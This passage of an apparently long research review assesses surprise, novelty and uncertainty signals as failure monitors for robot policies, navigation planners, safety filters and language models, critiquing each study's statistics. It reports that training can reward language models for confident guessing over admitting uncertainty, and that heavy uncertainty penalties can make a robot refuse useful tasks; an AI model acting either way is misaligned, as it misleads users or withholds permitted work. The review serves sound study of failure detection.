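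In the three simulated tasks, which have by far the most test runs, adding novelty to action entropy changed the balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. Chair pushing accounts for about four-fifths of the average gain. In that task, action entropy detected every failure but raised false alarms in 40% of the successful runs, and requiring novelty as well cut this to 7%. Only about 13 of the 20 test runs succeeded, so the drop amounts to roughly four runs and might not hold up in a larger test.

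In rope folding, the combined alarm reduced false alarms from 36% to 30% of ten successful runs, a difference of less than one run on average. It also detected failures later, after about 23 planning steps out of a limit of 70, compared with about nine for action entropy alone. If the aim is to stop the robot early, action entropy works better without the novelty score.

Römer and colleagues' tuning also makes the average gain less convincing. For each method, they chose a window length from 1 to 50 steps and one of three threshold types based on results from these same five tasks. That gives 150 settings for a single signal and 7,500 for the combination, which has two windows. The best of 7,500 settings will tend to look better than the best of 150 even if the extra signal adds no information, and the average gain in timestep-wise accuracy was only 0.02. In the chair task, which had the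 largest gain, no run lasted more than 22 steps, but the chosen windows were 25 and 50 steps long, so the "sliding" windows added up the whole run.

The scores measure more than how unfamiliar the conditions are. On average, both were higher in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under altered ones, whereas many novelty scores for images do not separate failure from unfamiliar conditions. It is less clear how early the scores warn of failure, because the study measures detection time against the time limit rather than against when the robot made its mistake. Some warnings may have come too late to prevent the failure.

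### Both signals or either?

Römer and colleagues also tried an alarm that goes off when either signal exceeds its threshold.

| Rule | Threshold type | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Either accepted | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 |
| Both required | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
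| Either accepted | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 |

The advantage of requiring both signals is fewer false alarms. The best both-signal rule detects two percentage points fewer failures than the best either-signal rule, but its false alarm rate is 22 points lower. The paper concludes that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions.

I think the thresholds explain much of this. If each signal goes off in 90% of failures and 40% of successes, independently of the other, requiring both detects 81% of failures with 16% false alarms. That is a balanced accuracy of 0.825, compared with 0.675 for accepting either. If stricter thresholds make each signal go off in 60% of failures and 10% of successes, the two figures swap, and accepting either gives 0.825. Each signal is equally informative at both settings, but loose thresholds favour requiring both and strict ones favour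 accepting either. In FIPER's results, the step-by-step thresholds were so loose that at least one signal exceeded its threshold in 95% of successful runs. With the stricter constant thresholds, the advantage of requiring both shrank from 0.25 to 0.05.

A fairer comparison would hold the false-alarm rate fixed or fit each signal's weight to data. Römer and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the two scores and found no improvement.

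### The choice of action signal

Action entropy was the better single signal in these tests, but an earlier study had favoured novelty. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented FAIL-Detect, which uses successful runs to set a time-varying threshold for a single score. The best of the nine scores they compared, logpZO, uses a flow model, a network that gradually transforms observations into random noise. The output for a familiar observation should resemble a draw from a standard normal distribution, so the novelty score is the output's squared distance from zero.

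The main action-based competitor was STAC, which samples 256 plans at each planning step and measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans over the period both cover. Xu and colleagues made 16 comparisons, using two measures of accuracy on four simulated tasks, each with and without a jolt to the camera. The novelty score logpZO came first in at least nine, STAC in four and random network distillation in two. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 for logpZO, and its warnings usually came after a successful run would have ended.

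Much of novelty's earlier lead may have come from the choice of STAC as the baseline, because STAC measures uncertainty poorly. When a policy settles on one of two good routes, its new plans differ sharply from the old ones, and STAC's score rises even though nothing is wrong. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC and the novelty score logpZO had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.68 and 0.69), and action entropy beat both with 0.74.

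FAIL-Detect also shows that thresholds can transfer badly. On real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills, thresholds set in familiar conditions often flagged nearly every successful run as a failure after a change such as a green towel in place of a white or grey one. New thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but the user has to know about the change and collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Even with the best score chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged only about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots.

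### Larger policies

FIPER's policies each performed a single task. Its two signals have since been tested on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. These models are much larger policies that also follow written instructions. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, scored 6,000 simulated runs in which they had moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered an object's appearance. They also tested a real arm on a black cup after it had learned to put a green one in a box.

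The paper's own signal estimates epistemic uncertainty by making small random changes to some of the model's weights, keeping the sampling noise fixed, and measuring how much the planned actions differ across five versions of the model. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones.

| Signal | Simulation | Real arm, new cup |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 0.736 | 0.948 |
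| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Disagreement after weight changes | 0.866 | 0.862 |

The simulations agree with FIPER in ranking action entropy above novelty, but the real arm reverses the order. Lee and Har suggest that novelty tracks failure more closely when there is only one task, though the reversal is based on just 50 runs and is not very secure. Novelty also beat action entropy in three of the 12 simulated test suites. In one of these, where objects had moved, action entropy did worse than chance (0.428) and novelty did somewhat better than chance (0.604). This suggests the two signals might help each other, but Lee and Har did not test them in combination.

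The test is not an exact replication because it used only five sampled plans per step, which limits the entropy to 2.3 bits for each future step, and measured novelty in features close to the model's action output. The AUROCs are also probably too high. They use the highest score in each run, and a failed run usually continues to the time limit while a successful one stops early. A longer run has more chances to reach a high score, and run length alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly. All four signals share this advantage, so their ranking is more informative than their absolute AUROCs.

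*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines novelty with an action signal on π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. Sampling dozens of plans from such models is too slow for live use, so it uses signals that add only 1% to 2% to the computing time. Novelty is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's last-layer features and those of its training data. The action signal, plan consistency, compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. The alarm goes off when either signal exceeds its threshold, unlike FIPER's.

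The two signals detected different failures. Plan consistency worked well when the robot moved jerkily, and novelty worked better when it retried a failed action endlessly or fell back on some default movement. But the combination was no more accurate than plan consistency alone. Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when an alarm finds most failures and few of its warnings are false. Over six real tasks and both models, the area averaged 0.86 for the combination, 0.89 for plan consistency and 0.82 for novelty. Adding novelty to plan consistency raised the area from 0.83 to 0.91 when X-VLA opened drawers. It lowered the area from 0.99 to 0.74 when π0.5 did the kitchen task, because the combined alarm goes off when either signal does and so includes novelty's false alarms.

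The stronger argument for using novelty is that it can speed up detection. On a measure that combines precision with detection time, where lower is better, the combination scored 0.18 and plan consistency scored 0.27 with X-VLA in simulation. With π0.5 there was no gain (0.47 and 0.46). Neither signal catches a robot that confidently stops too early, or one that moves smoothly through a familiar scene without following its instructions.

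*VLA-Scope* (2026) learns its weights from data instead of using a fixed rule. It uses logistic regression to predict eventual failure from features of the actions, a running average of the model's internal features, and a category of unfamiliarity inferred from the first image and the instruction. This is closer to the test for incremental information, which fits a predictor with and without the surprise signal, but fitting the regression requires recorded failures as well as successes.

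### Learning from recorded failures

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, worked with a four-legged robot whose camera reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. They could film as many failures as they liked, because a bad view of a gauge harms nobody during data collection.

The method uses two world models, networks that predict the next video frame from the current one. One was trained on 14 videos of successful readings and the other on 14 videos of known failures, such as a blocked or badly angled view. Each model's score is the gap between the predicted and actual next frame in a compressed representation, a form of surprise available as soon as that frame arrives. Each model has its own conformal threshold, and the two scores together determine the label.

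| Error of the success model | Error of the failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Success |
| High | Low | Known failure |
| High | High | Anomaly |

With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the system correctly labelled 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of anomalies such as glare and blur. At the 95th percentile, it correctly labelled only 76% of successes and 77% of anomalies. Ho and colleagues chose the 90th percentile after seeing the test results.

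The success model alone flagged 94% of the anomalies, including every one that the failure model flagged, so recorded failures did not help to find them. The failure model adds a diagnosis, which lets the robot respond differently to different problems. It zooms in on a blurry gauge and puts a blocked one on a list to revisit.

These accuracies are much higher than FAIL-Detect's, but the task is easier for a surprise signal. A failure here is a bad view, which is visible in the frames the model scores, whereas a robot can drop a cup in a familiar scene. A person steered the robot during the recordings, so there was no policy whose action uncertainty could serve as a baseline. On the recorded ten-second clips, the labels came about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer could tell the outcome. On the live robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because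 the models ran on a remote computer.

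## Robot navigation: when model uncertainty is the wrong warning

FIPER's alarm can stop a robot, but it doesn't help the robot find a safer way to the goal. A robot that plans its route can use a warning signal earlier, while it is still comparing routes. It compares them using a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow each action. The planner simulates many sequences of actions and scores each one. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the best score, then plans again from its new position.

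A plan may look cheap only because the simulator is wrong about it. To guard against this, developers often train an ensemble of simulators and measure how much their predictions disagree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats high disagreement as a sign that the simulator is extrapolating beyond its training data. The planner can then minimise

$$C=\text{distance left to the goal}+\lambda U,$$

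where $U$ is the disagreement along the planned route and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. MOPO, a well-known method for training robots on recorded data, similarly subtracts the simulator's uncertainty from the rewards it predicts.

Disagreement is sometimes worth seeking out. A method called Plan2Explore uses it as a reward, to send a robot where its simulator has most to learn. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that large penalties can make a robot avoid everything uncertain, so that it may refuse useful tasks and never collect the data that would make it less uncertain.

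### A penalty that raised collisions

The penalty makes a robot safer only if the simulator is uncertain about the dangerous routes. In the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested this with a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances in 32 directions with a laser scanner (lidar), and any collision ended the run. Each time it planned, it compared 50 sequences of ten actions.

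Wang compared four penalties using the same planner and world model. One was the model's uncertainty. Another came from a collision predictor, a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether the robot then collided. The other two used the planned route's smallest distance to an obstacle and the time until the robot would come within 0.4 metres of one. Each cell of the table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision, and every cell uses the same 200 starting layouts.

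| Penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | AUROC for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Distance to obstacles | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The uncertainty penalty appears to have made the robot less safe, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the other penalties worked better. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, or 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. If the two sets of runs were independent, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.08. A test that used the shared layouts might be more decisive, but Wang reports one only for uncertainty against the collision predictor at weight 5 (p below 0.0001).

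The collision predictor cut collisions by slightly less than half, from 26% to 14%, though Wang also claims a cut of "an order of magnitude". Only the distance reading achieved a reduction that large, and it had the considerable advantage of using the obstacles' observed positions. Its perfect AUROC is almost guaranteed by definition, since a collision means the distance has reached zero.

The collision predictor's AUROC of 0.97 is harder to explain. The paper lists its inputs as the robot's position, heading, velocities and action. None of these describe the obstacles, which started in new random places in every run, so the predictor should not have scored that high. It may have received inputs the paper doesn't list, or something in the recorded movements may have revealed the collisions.

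The baseline is also weak. With a weight of zero, the planner's cost doesn't account for obstacles, so almost any information about them should help. Wang never combined two penalties, so the experiment doesn't show whether uncertainty would help a planner that already avoids obstacles. The 26% is also puzzling, because it matches none of the collision rates the paper reports elsewhere for four world models under the same planner (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%).

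### Why danger and uncertainty differ

Wang's explanation is that uncertainty is high where motion is hard to predict, while risk is high close to obstacles. A simulator can predict very accurately that a robot will pass 10 cm from a wall, so uncertainty can be low where risk is high. A hypothetical choice between two routes shows the penalty's effect in such a case.

| Route | Distance left to goal | Uncertainty | Nearest obstacle | Cost at weight 0 | Cost at weight 5 |
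|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2 m | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Narrow gap | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 m | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The penalty makes the robot take the gap, where a small steering error would cause a collision, instead of crossing the open floor.

Across about 50,000 states that the robot visited, uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, whose paths are easy to predict once the robot has seen them. Wang attributes the extra collisions to the negative correlation, but it is very close to zero. The AUROC of 0.60 also means that uncertainty was on average slightly higher in states that led to collisions. These figures better explain why the penalty gave so little benefit than why it did harm. They also compare different states, whereas a planner has to compare 50 plans that start from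 the same state.

A more accurate simulator didn't help much either. Training one of the models on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its prediction error by 70%, but the collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. This may be partly because some errors affect every plan equally. If a simulator makes all 50 plans look worse than they are by the same amount, the robot still chooses the same plan. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which noise in one quantity that mattered for a decision sent a simulated agent into a hazard in 35 of 240 runs. The model's total prediction error didn't indicate which runs would fail.

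Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in action can turn a safe outcome into a crash. Uncertainty penalties work better in smoother, fully observed tasks. The experiment doesn't provide evidence for surprise as a warning signal, because the three successful penalties measure how close the robot is to harm rather than how unusual its inputs are or how wrong its predictions were. The collision predictor resembles a loss predictor, but it estimates damage to the robot instead of the world model's error.

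### When avoiding the unfamiliar works

Uncertainty did improve safety in the experiments in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). A safety filter estimates how close a robot would come to failure after an action, even if it then acted as safely as possible, and overrides the action if that is too close. Seo and colleagues started with a filter that recognised known failures and added a rule that very uncertain predictions also count as failures. They used conformal prediction on familiar runs to set the uncertainty threshold.

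In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and input density | 66% | 24% | 10% |

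The filter in the last row uses input surprise, measured by the density of the current state and action in the training data. It also reduced failures, but by less than the disagreement filter did. Neither filter used both signals, so the table can't show what surprise would add to disagreement.

A novelty score can miss danger if it checks only the state a world model predicts, as a test with a simulated car shows. The training data contained no runs into the unsafe area. A filter based on ensemble disagreement separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A density score reached 0.92 when computed on both the state and the action, but only 0.77 on the predicted state alone. World models tend to predict familiar states even when the situation is unfamiliar. In one example, the car drove into an area missing from the training data, and the model predicted that it would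 reappear somewhere safe. The density score gave no warning because that predicted state looked normal.

These results are compatible with Wang's. In the car test, the unsafe area was unfamiliar by design, while Wang's robot had seen many obstacles in training and could predict them well. Seo and colleagues also kept a separate signal for known dangers, so they needed uncertainty only for unknown ones. They acknowledge that predictions can still be wrong in familiar conditions, where their filter gives no protection.

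### Ranking errors without measuring them

Disagreement among a simulator's predictors may be a good guide to the simulator's own errors even if it is a poor guide to danger. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined this in a published simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator has an ensemble of five predictors, and its developers subtract the predictors' disagreement from the reward during training.

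Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error. Both tend to grow with each step, so a simple step counter would also rank errors fairly well, but disagreement did better over forecasts of eight steps or more.

The spread was far too small as a measure of error size. If errors are normally distributed and the spread is right, about 68% of errors should be smaller than the spread. Only 16% were at one step, and only 4.6% were over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps, and by 42 over 368 steps.

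Because the factor grows with the length of the forecast, no single threshold on the spread works. Suppose a user can tolerate errors of about 1 unit. At one step, a spread of 0.15 corresponds to an error of about 1.0, so 0.15 looks like a sensible limit. Over 100 steps, the same spread corresponds to an error of about 4.7, so a rule that stops the robot at that limit would react much too late. A penalty has a similar problem because the planner has to trade it off against the reward, and changing the penalty's weight could correct only a constant factor. A planner that compares routes of equal length might still choose well.

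Singh traces part of the shortfall to how the ensemble works. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. After each step, the program also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five, which prevents their differences from building up. When each predictor continued from its own forecasts instead, the share of errors within the spread over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, which is still less than half of what it should be.

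With a separate correction for each forecast length, close to 68% of the published simulator's errors fell within the corrected spread, as they should, but large errors remained too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within twice the corrected spread, when 95% should have. For models that Singh trained and then tested on new recordings, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks. These results come from one robot walking in one way, and Singh did not train a robot with the faulty penalty, so the practical harm is unknown.

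### Prediction error as a warning

A robot that moves can soon compare each prediction with what happened. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on this comparison and tested it against the disagreement filter of Seo and colleagues. Let $\hat z_t$ be the state that the world model predicted and $z_t$ the state inferred from the latest camera image, both as lists of numbers. The prediction error is

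$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert.$$

This is a form of outcome surprise. When the forecast is a normal distribution with a fixed, equal spread in every direction, surprise rises with the square of $e_t$.

The filter keeps a list of recent errors and uses a high percentile of them as a radius around the next predicted state. The safety check uses the worst state within that radius. The percentile starts at the 80th. Each error larger than the radius raises it by 4 points, and each smaller one lowers it by 1, so three large errors in a row from the start move it to the 92nd. An upper limit on the radius excludes absurd states.

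In the clearest test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below its threshold, and the car hit an obstacle. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and with the new filter the car avoided the obstacle. The ensemble's members had all learned from the same data, in which the same actions always moved the car at the normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. The slippery zone is a case of concept drift.

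The results were more mixed for a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In familiar conditions, the filter based on prediction error had the fewest failures. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's timing or delayed its camera images, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled before finishing. Under these changes, the filter based on prediction error had the highest success rate.

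They also replayed recordings of 480 runs in which a real arm threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Both filters prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. When the images were delayed, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

These are some of the best results for surprise in robotics, but they don't isolate the effect of the signal because the two filters also respond differently. The disagreement filter treats uncertain states as failures, while the new filter widens its safety margin. Prediction error also comes too late to protect the car from an obstacle right at the edge of the slippery zone, though it can protect it from one further in. Disagreement is available before the robot moves, so using both would be natural, but the study doesn't test a combination.

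### Filtering out faulty sensors

A large prediction error can also mean that the sensor is wrong and the world model is right. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to decide which sensors to ignore. Their measure is how much a new observation changes the model's belief about the current state:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{belief after the observation}\,\big\|\,\text{belief before it}\big).$$

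This measure belongs to the information-gain family of surprise measures. The choice of family may not matter much here. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) compared this measure with outcome surprise in networks shown possible and impossible physical events, and found only slight differences.

The filter first ranks the sensors by how much surprise each produces alone. It then switches the sensors off one at a time, most surprising first, and keeps the combination that gives the lowest surprise. The researchers also trained the world model with random sensors missing, so that a blank input would not be surprising.

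The method was tested on three driving tasks in the CARLA simulator: stopping at a stop sign, turning right, and driving on a four-lane road. Up to five inputs were corrupted with random noise, glare, unstable contrast or delay. An ordinary agent's scores fell steeply as more inputs failed, often ending near or below zero, while the filtered agent's fell only slightly. The filtered agent also did better than one trained with missing sensors but given no way to choose among them, which suggests that surprise added a benefit beyond the training. In three navigation tasks with hazards, the filtered agent again performed best when cameras were corrupted.

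At least one sensor always worked in these tests, which makes the problem much easier. The study also had no baseline that selected sensors by predictive uncertainty, so it can't show that surprise was needed. The filter may also switch off the only camera that can see a child running into the road, because that camera will be the most surprising sensor. The driving tests varied sensor quality but not events on the road, so they don't show how often this would happen.

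With a single sensor, the agent can't switch to another, so it rejects bad images and relies on the world model's predictions until a good image arrives. The main version decides whether to reject an image by how badly the model reconstructs it. In a further test on the four-lane road, Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. The table gives average driving scores when 75% of images were corrupted.

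| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |
| Blocked areas | 484 | 276 |

The classifier did much better on the noise it was trained to recognise and on blocked areas, but very badly on the other three faults. Surprise never scored as high as the classifier did on those two faults, but all its averages in the table were above zero, and it needed no examples of faults. Scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 131 to 333 for surprise. Surprise is more useful for faults nobody anticipated, but a designer who knows which faults to expect would do better to train a detector for them.

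### An agent that monitors itself

Designers fixed how the navigation and driving systems use surprise. An agent might instead learn how to use it. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave a small simulated agent separate outputs for confidence, uncertainty and surprise, where surprise was the error in predicting the agent's own next internal state. The agent lived on a ring with five food sources and two predators, and its score was meals per death.

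In the first design, the agent received these outputs as extra inputs that it could use or ignore, and it ignored them. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence stayed near 0.47, and changing it artificially had almost no effect on the agent's choices. In the same run, surprise levelled off after about 200 steps and did not respond when the agent died. The training did little to prevent this, because it rewarded accurate predictions of the agent's internal state but did not require the confidence output to match how often the agent succeeded.

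The second design used the signals to control the agent. Low confidence made it explore more, high surprise made the fast and slow parts of its network exchange information, and a forecast of its own internal state influenced its choice of action. Xie tested both designs in a changing world where predators switched between aggressive and passive phases, 30% of the food was poisonous, and observations were noisy. The table gives average scores over 20 training runs of 50,000 steps.

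| Agent | Meals per death |
|---|---|
| Monitoring signals as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Only surprise in control | 0.94 |
| Only confidence in control | 0.96 |
| No monitoring | 1.03 |
| All signals in control | 1.08 |
| Larger network, no monitoring | 1.18 |

The agent did better when the signals controlled its behavior than when it received them as optional inputs (p = 0.06), but not clearly better than with no monitoring (p = 0.67). A plain network with about the same number of parameters as the monitored agent scored highest, although that difference could also be due to chance. With surprise as the only signal, the agent did slightly worse than with no monitoring.

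The world in Xie's experiment had regime changes, so surprise should have been useful. But the agent was tiny, with about 38,000 parameters, and its surprise signal measured changes inside its own network rather than errors about predators or food. The signal also only triggered communication between parts of the network, whereas Cao and Bansal's filter used surprise directly to widen the safety margin. Neither design used the uncertainty output to control anything, so Xie's experiment can't show whether surprise would have added anything to it.

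## Language models: surprise at the input and errors in the answer

A robot's world model can be checked against the next camera frame, and a language model can be checked similarly against each token it reads. Tokens are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A prompt (the text a user supplies) already contains the tokens being predicted, so anyone with access to the probabilities can compute the model's surprise and entropy for the whole prompt before it starts to answer.

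This is outcome surprise for the model's forecast of the next token, but only input surprise for its answer, which doesn't exist yet.

### Equal surprise, different expectations

Suppose a model reads "My favourite fruit is the" and considers 20 fruits equally likely, and the next word is "mango". It then reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95% and "Lyon" 5%, but the next word is "Lyon". If each word is a single token, the figures in nats are as follows.

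| Next word | Probability | Surprise | Entropy | Excess surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |

Surprise alone can't distinguish the two words, and entropy is higher for the harmless sentence. Only excess surprise singles out "Lyon", but it doesn't show whether the writer made a mistake or a joke. A model that gave the word a very low probability may still answer a question about the sentence correctly.

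Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that surprise values differ substantially between models and can shift with modest changes to the surrounding text. A threshold that suits one model or prompt format may therefore not suit another.

### Predicting errors from the prompt

In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict a model's errors from the prompt alone. They tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to decide how a sentence used an expression, for example whether an idiom was literal or figurative. Two of the five datasets covered metaphors, one idioms, and two metonymy, as when "Washington" means the US government.

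For each token in the sentence, the researchers computed four measures:

- surprise;
- the entropy of the forecast for that position;
- confidence-weighted surprise, which adds a penalty if the forecast was far from one that puts 90% on the token that appeared;
- contextual influence, which is how much the token raises the log-probability of the next one.

They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the sentence and trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Another version added features from the words in and around the expression, which requires someone to mark where the expression is.

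The score was F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught. The table gives some of the neural network's results, as percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Best simple baseline | Sentence features | With features around the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Idioms | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Metaphors (TroFi) | 89.2 | 89.2 | 84.6 |
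| Llama, 8 billion | Idioms | 0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Metaphors (TroFi) | 0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Idioms | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Metaphors (TroFi) | 0 | 26.1 | 35.2 |

In the paper's results, the gains from the sentence features are in the larger models, where the baselines often caught no errors at all. For the three smallest models, these features beat the best baseline in only 2 of 30 comparisons. This contradicts the paper's claim that the gains are especially visible in the smaller models.

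F1 makes these results hard to judge, because it depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. A classifier that always predicts an error scores 50 if a third of the answers are wrong and 98.9 if 97.8% are wrong. Every baseline and the sentence features scored exactly 98.9 for the smallest Llama model on one metonymy dataset, so those classifiers had probably learned to predict an error every time. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

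The paper leaves open whether surprise improves on uncertainty, because it doesn't compare its features with entropy alone or with the model's confidence in its answer. One of its baselines is the mean log-probability of the sentence, which is average surprise with the sign reversed. Another is the average of the largest next-token probability, a simple measure of certainty while reading. Both scored zero with the neural network in the last four rows of the table, so average surprise by itself was not what helped there.

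The researchers also removed one measure at a time. Across all 35 combinations of model and dataset, the neural network's F1 fell by an average of 0.7 points without surprise, 2.2 without entropy and 2.9 without contextual influence. With logistic regression, removing surprise or entropy made almost no difference on average. These figures suggest that entropy contributes more than surprise, but they don't isolate the effect of either. Confidence-weighted surprise contains ordinary surprise as its first term, so the test "without surprise" still included surprise.

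### Surprise and entropy inside the network

Evidence that a language model tracks surprise and entropy separately would at least show that the two signals can serve different purposes. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for both inside Llama-3.1-70B. They recorded the network's activity at one layer as it read each token, grouped the recordings by ranges of the token's surprise, and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the activity carries information about surprise. Grouping by entropy or by excess surprise also produced ordered curves.

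A curve like this doesn't prove that the network uses the quantity. Surprise and entropy also tend to rise together in ordinary text, so the curve for one may partly reflect the other. The researchers therefore pushed the network's activity along each curve and measured the entropy of its next forecast. Pushing it along the surprise curve changed the forecast's entropy by roughly as much as the change in surprise that the push represented. Pushing it along the entropy curve over a range of 0.93 nats changed the forecast's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text.

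This suggests that the network represents surprise and entropy at least partly separately, and that only the surprise representation has much influence on how certain its next prediction is. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments altered different layers by different amounts. The study also doesn't report how far the surprise and entropy directions overlap.

A simpler experiment supports the link from surprise to later uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added one token of varying probability, and compared the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The results roughly followed a straight line:

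$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The slope $a$ was similar in all conditions. Outside chat, $\beta$ was close to zero, so "mango" would barely change the entropy, while "Lyon" would raise it. By the time the model answers, its uncertainty may already reflect some of the information in its surprise at the prompt, as happens in models that infer regime changes, and surprise would then add less. The study didn't test whether any of these signals predicts wrong answers.

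In chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Models were also more certain when reading their own text. Each of five large models had lower entropy on its own answers to 20 questions than on any other model's answers to them. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about 2 billion. Some of the certainty in a model's answer therefore comes from the chat format and from reading its own text, neither of which makes the answer more likely to be true.

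### A detector outside the model

A separate detector does not rely on the language model's own certainty. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes two proof-of-concept systems built around a frozen encoder, a network with fixed weights that turns an image or text into numbers.

In the first system, a small predictor reconstructs an image's full encoding from a partly hidden version, and its error is the measure of surprise. This error separated familiar image classes from new ones with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. The system then stored only surprising examples in memory, which halved the number stored and left retention of old classes about the same (84.2% against 83.7%). These results come from a single random seed, so the small difference in retention could easily be chance.

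The second system controls a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text. It defines "surprise" differently, as one minus a calibrated similarity between the new input and the closest match in memory. If surprise is below 0.35, the system instructs the model to answer assertively. Between 0.35 and 0.65 the model hedges, and above 0.65 it says the concept is new and asks for an explanation. Calibration is needed because even unrelated items had a raw similarity of about 0.72. Before Mouchon corrected for this, one new image scored 0.39, in the hedging range, and the model began to invent things about it.

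Mouchon tested three ways of separating 15 concepts the system had been taught from 15 it had never been taught, and repeated the test with eight random draws. The AUROC was 0.966 for the detector, 0.618 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.292 (worse than guessing) for the probability the model gave to "yes, I know".

The comparison is strongly biased towards the detector, which works by searching the system's memory, because a concept counted as "known" only if somebody had stored it in that memory. The detector also measures whether a concept is new, not whether the answer is wrong. In a separate test with images of unknown objects, the vision-language model always declined to name them, with or without the detector. The system is a plausible way to make a model indicate when it lacks knowledge, but there is little evidence that using surprise as a signal prevents errors.

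### Confident errors

Low entropy is most misleading when a model is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing encourage confident errors because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that learns to guess will often sound more certain than it should.

Ignorance is only one cause of confident errors, because models also make them on questions they can answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters trivia and search questions, and kept those that a model consistently got right when asked directly. They then reworded the prompts without changing their meaning and recorded the wrong answers. Confident errors occurred at rates of 9% to 43%.

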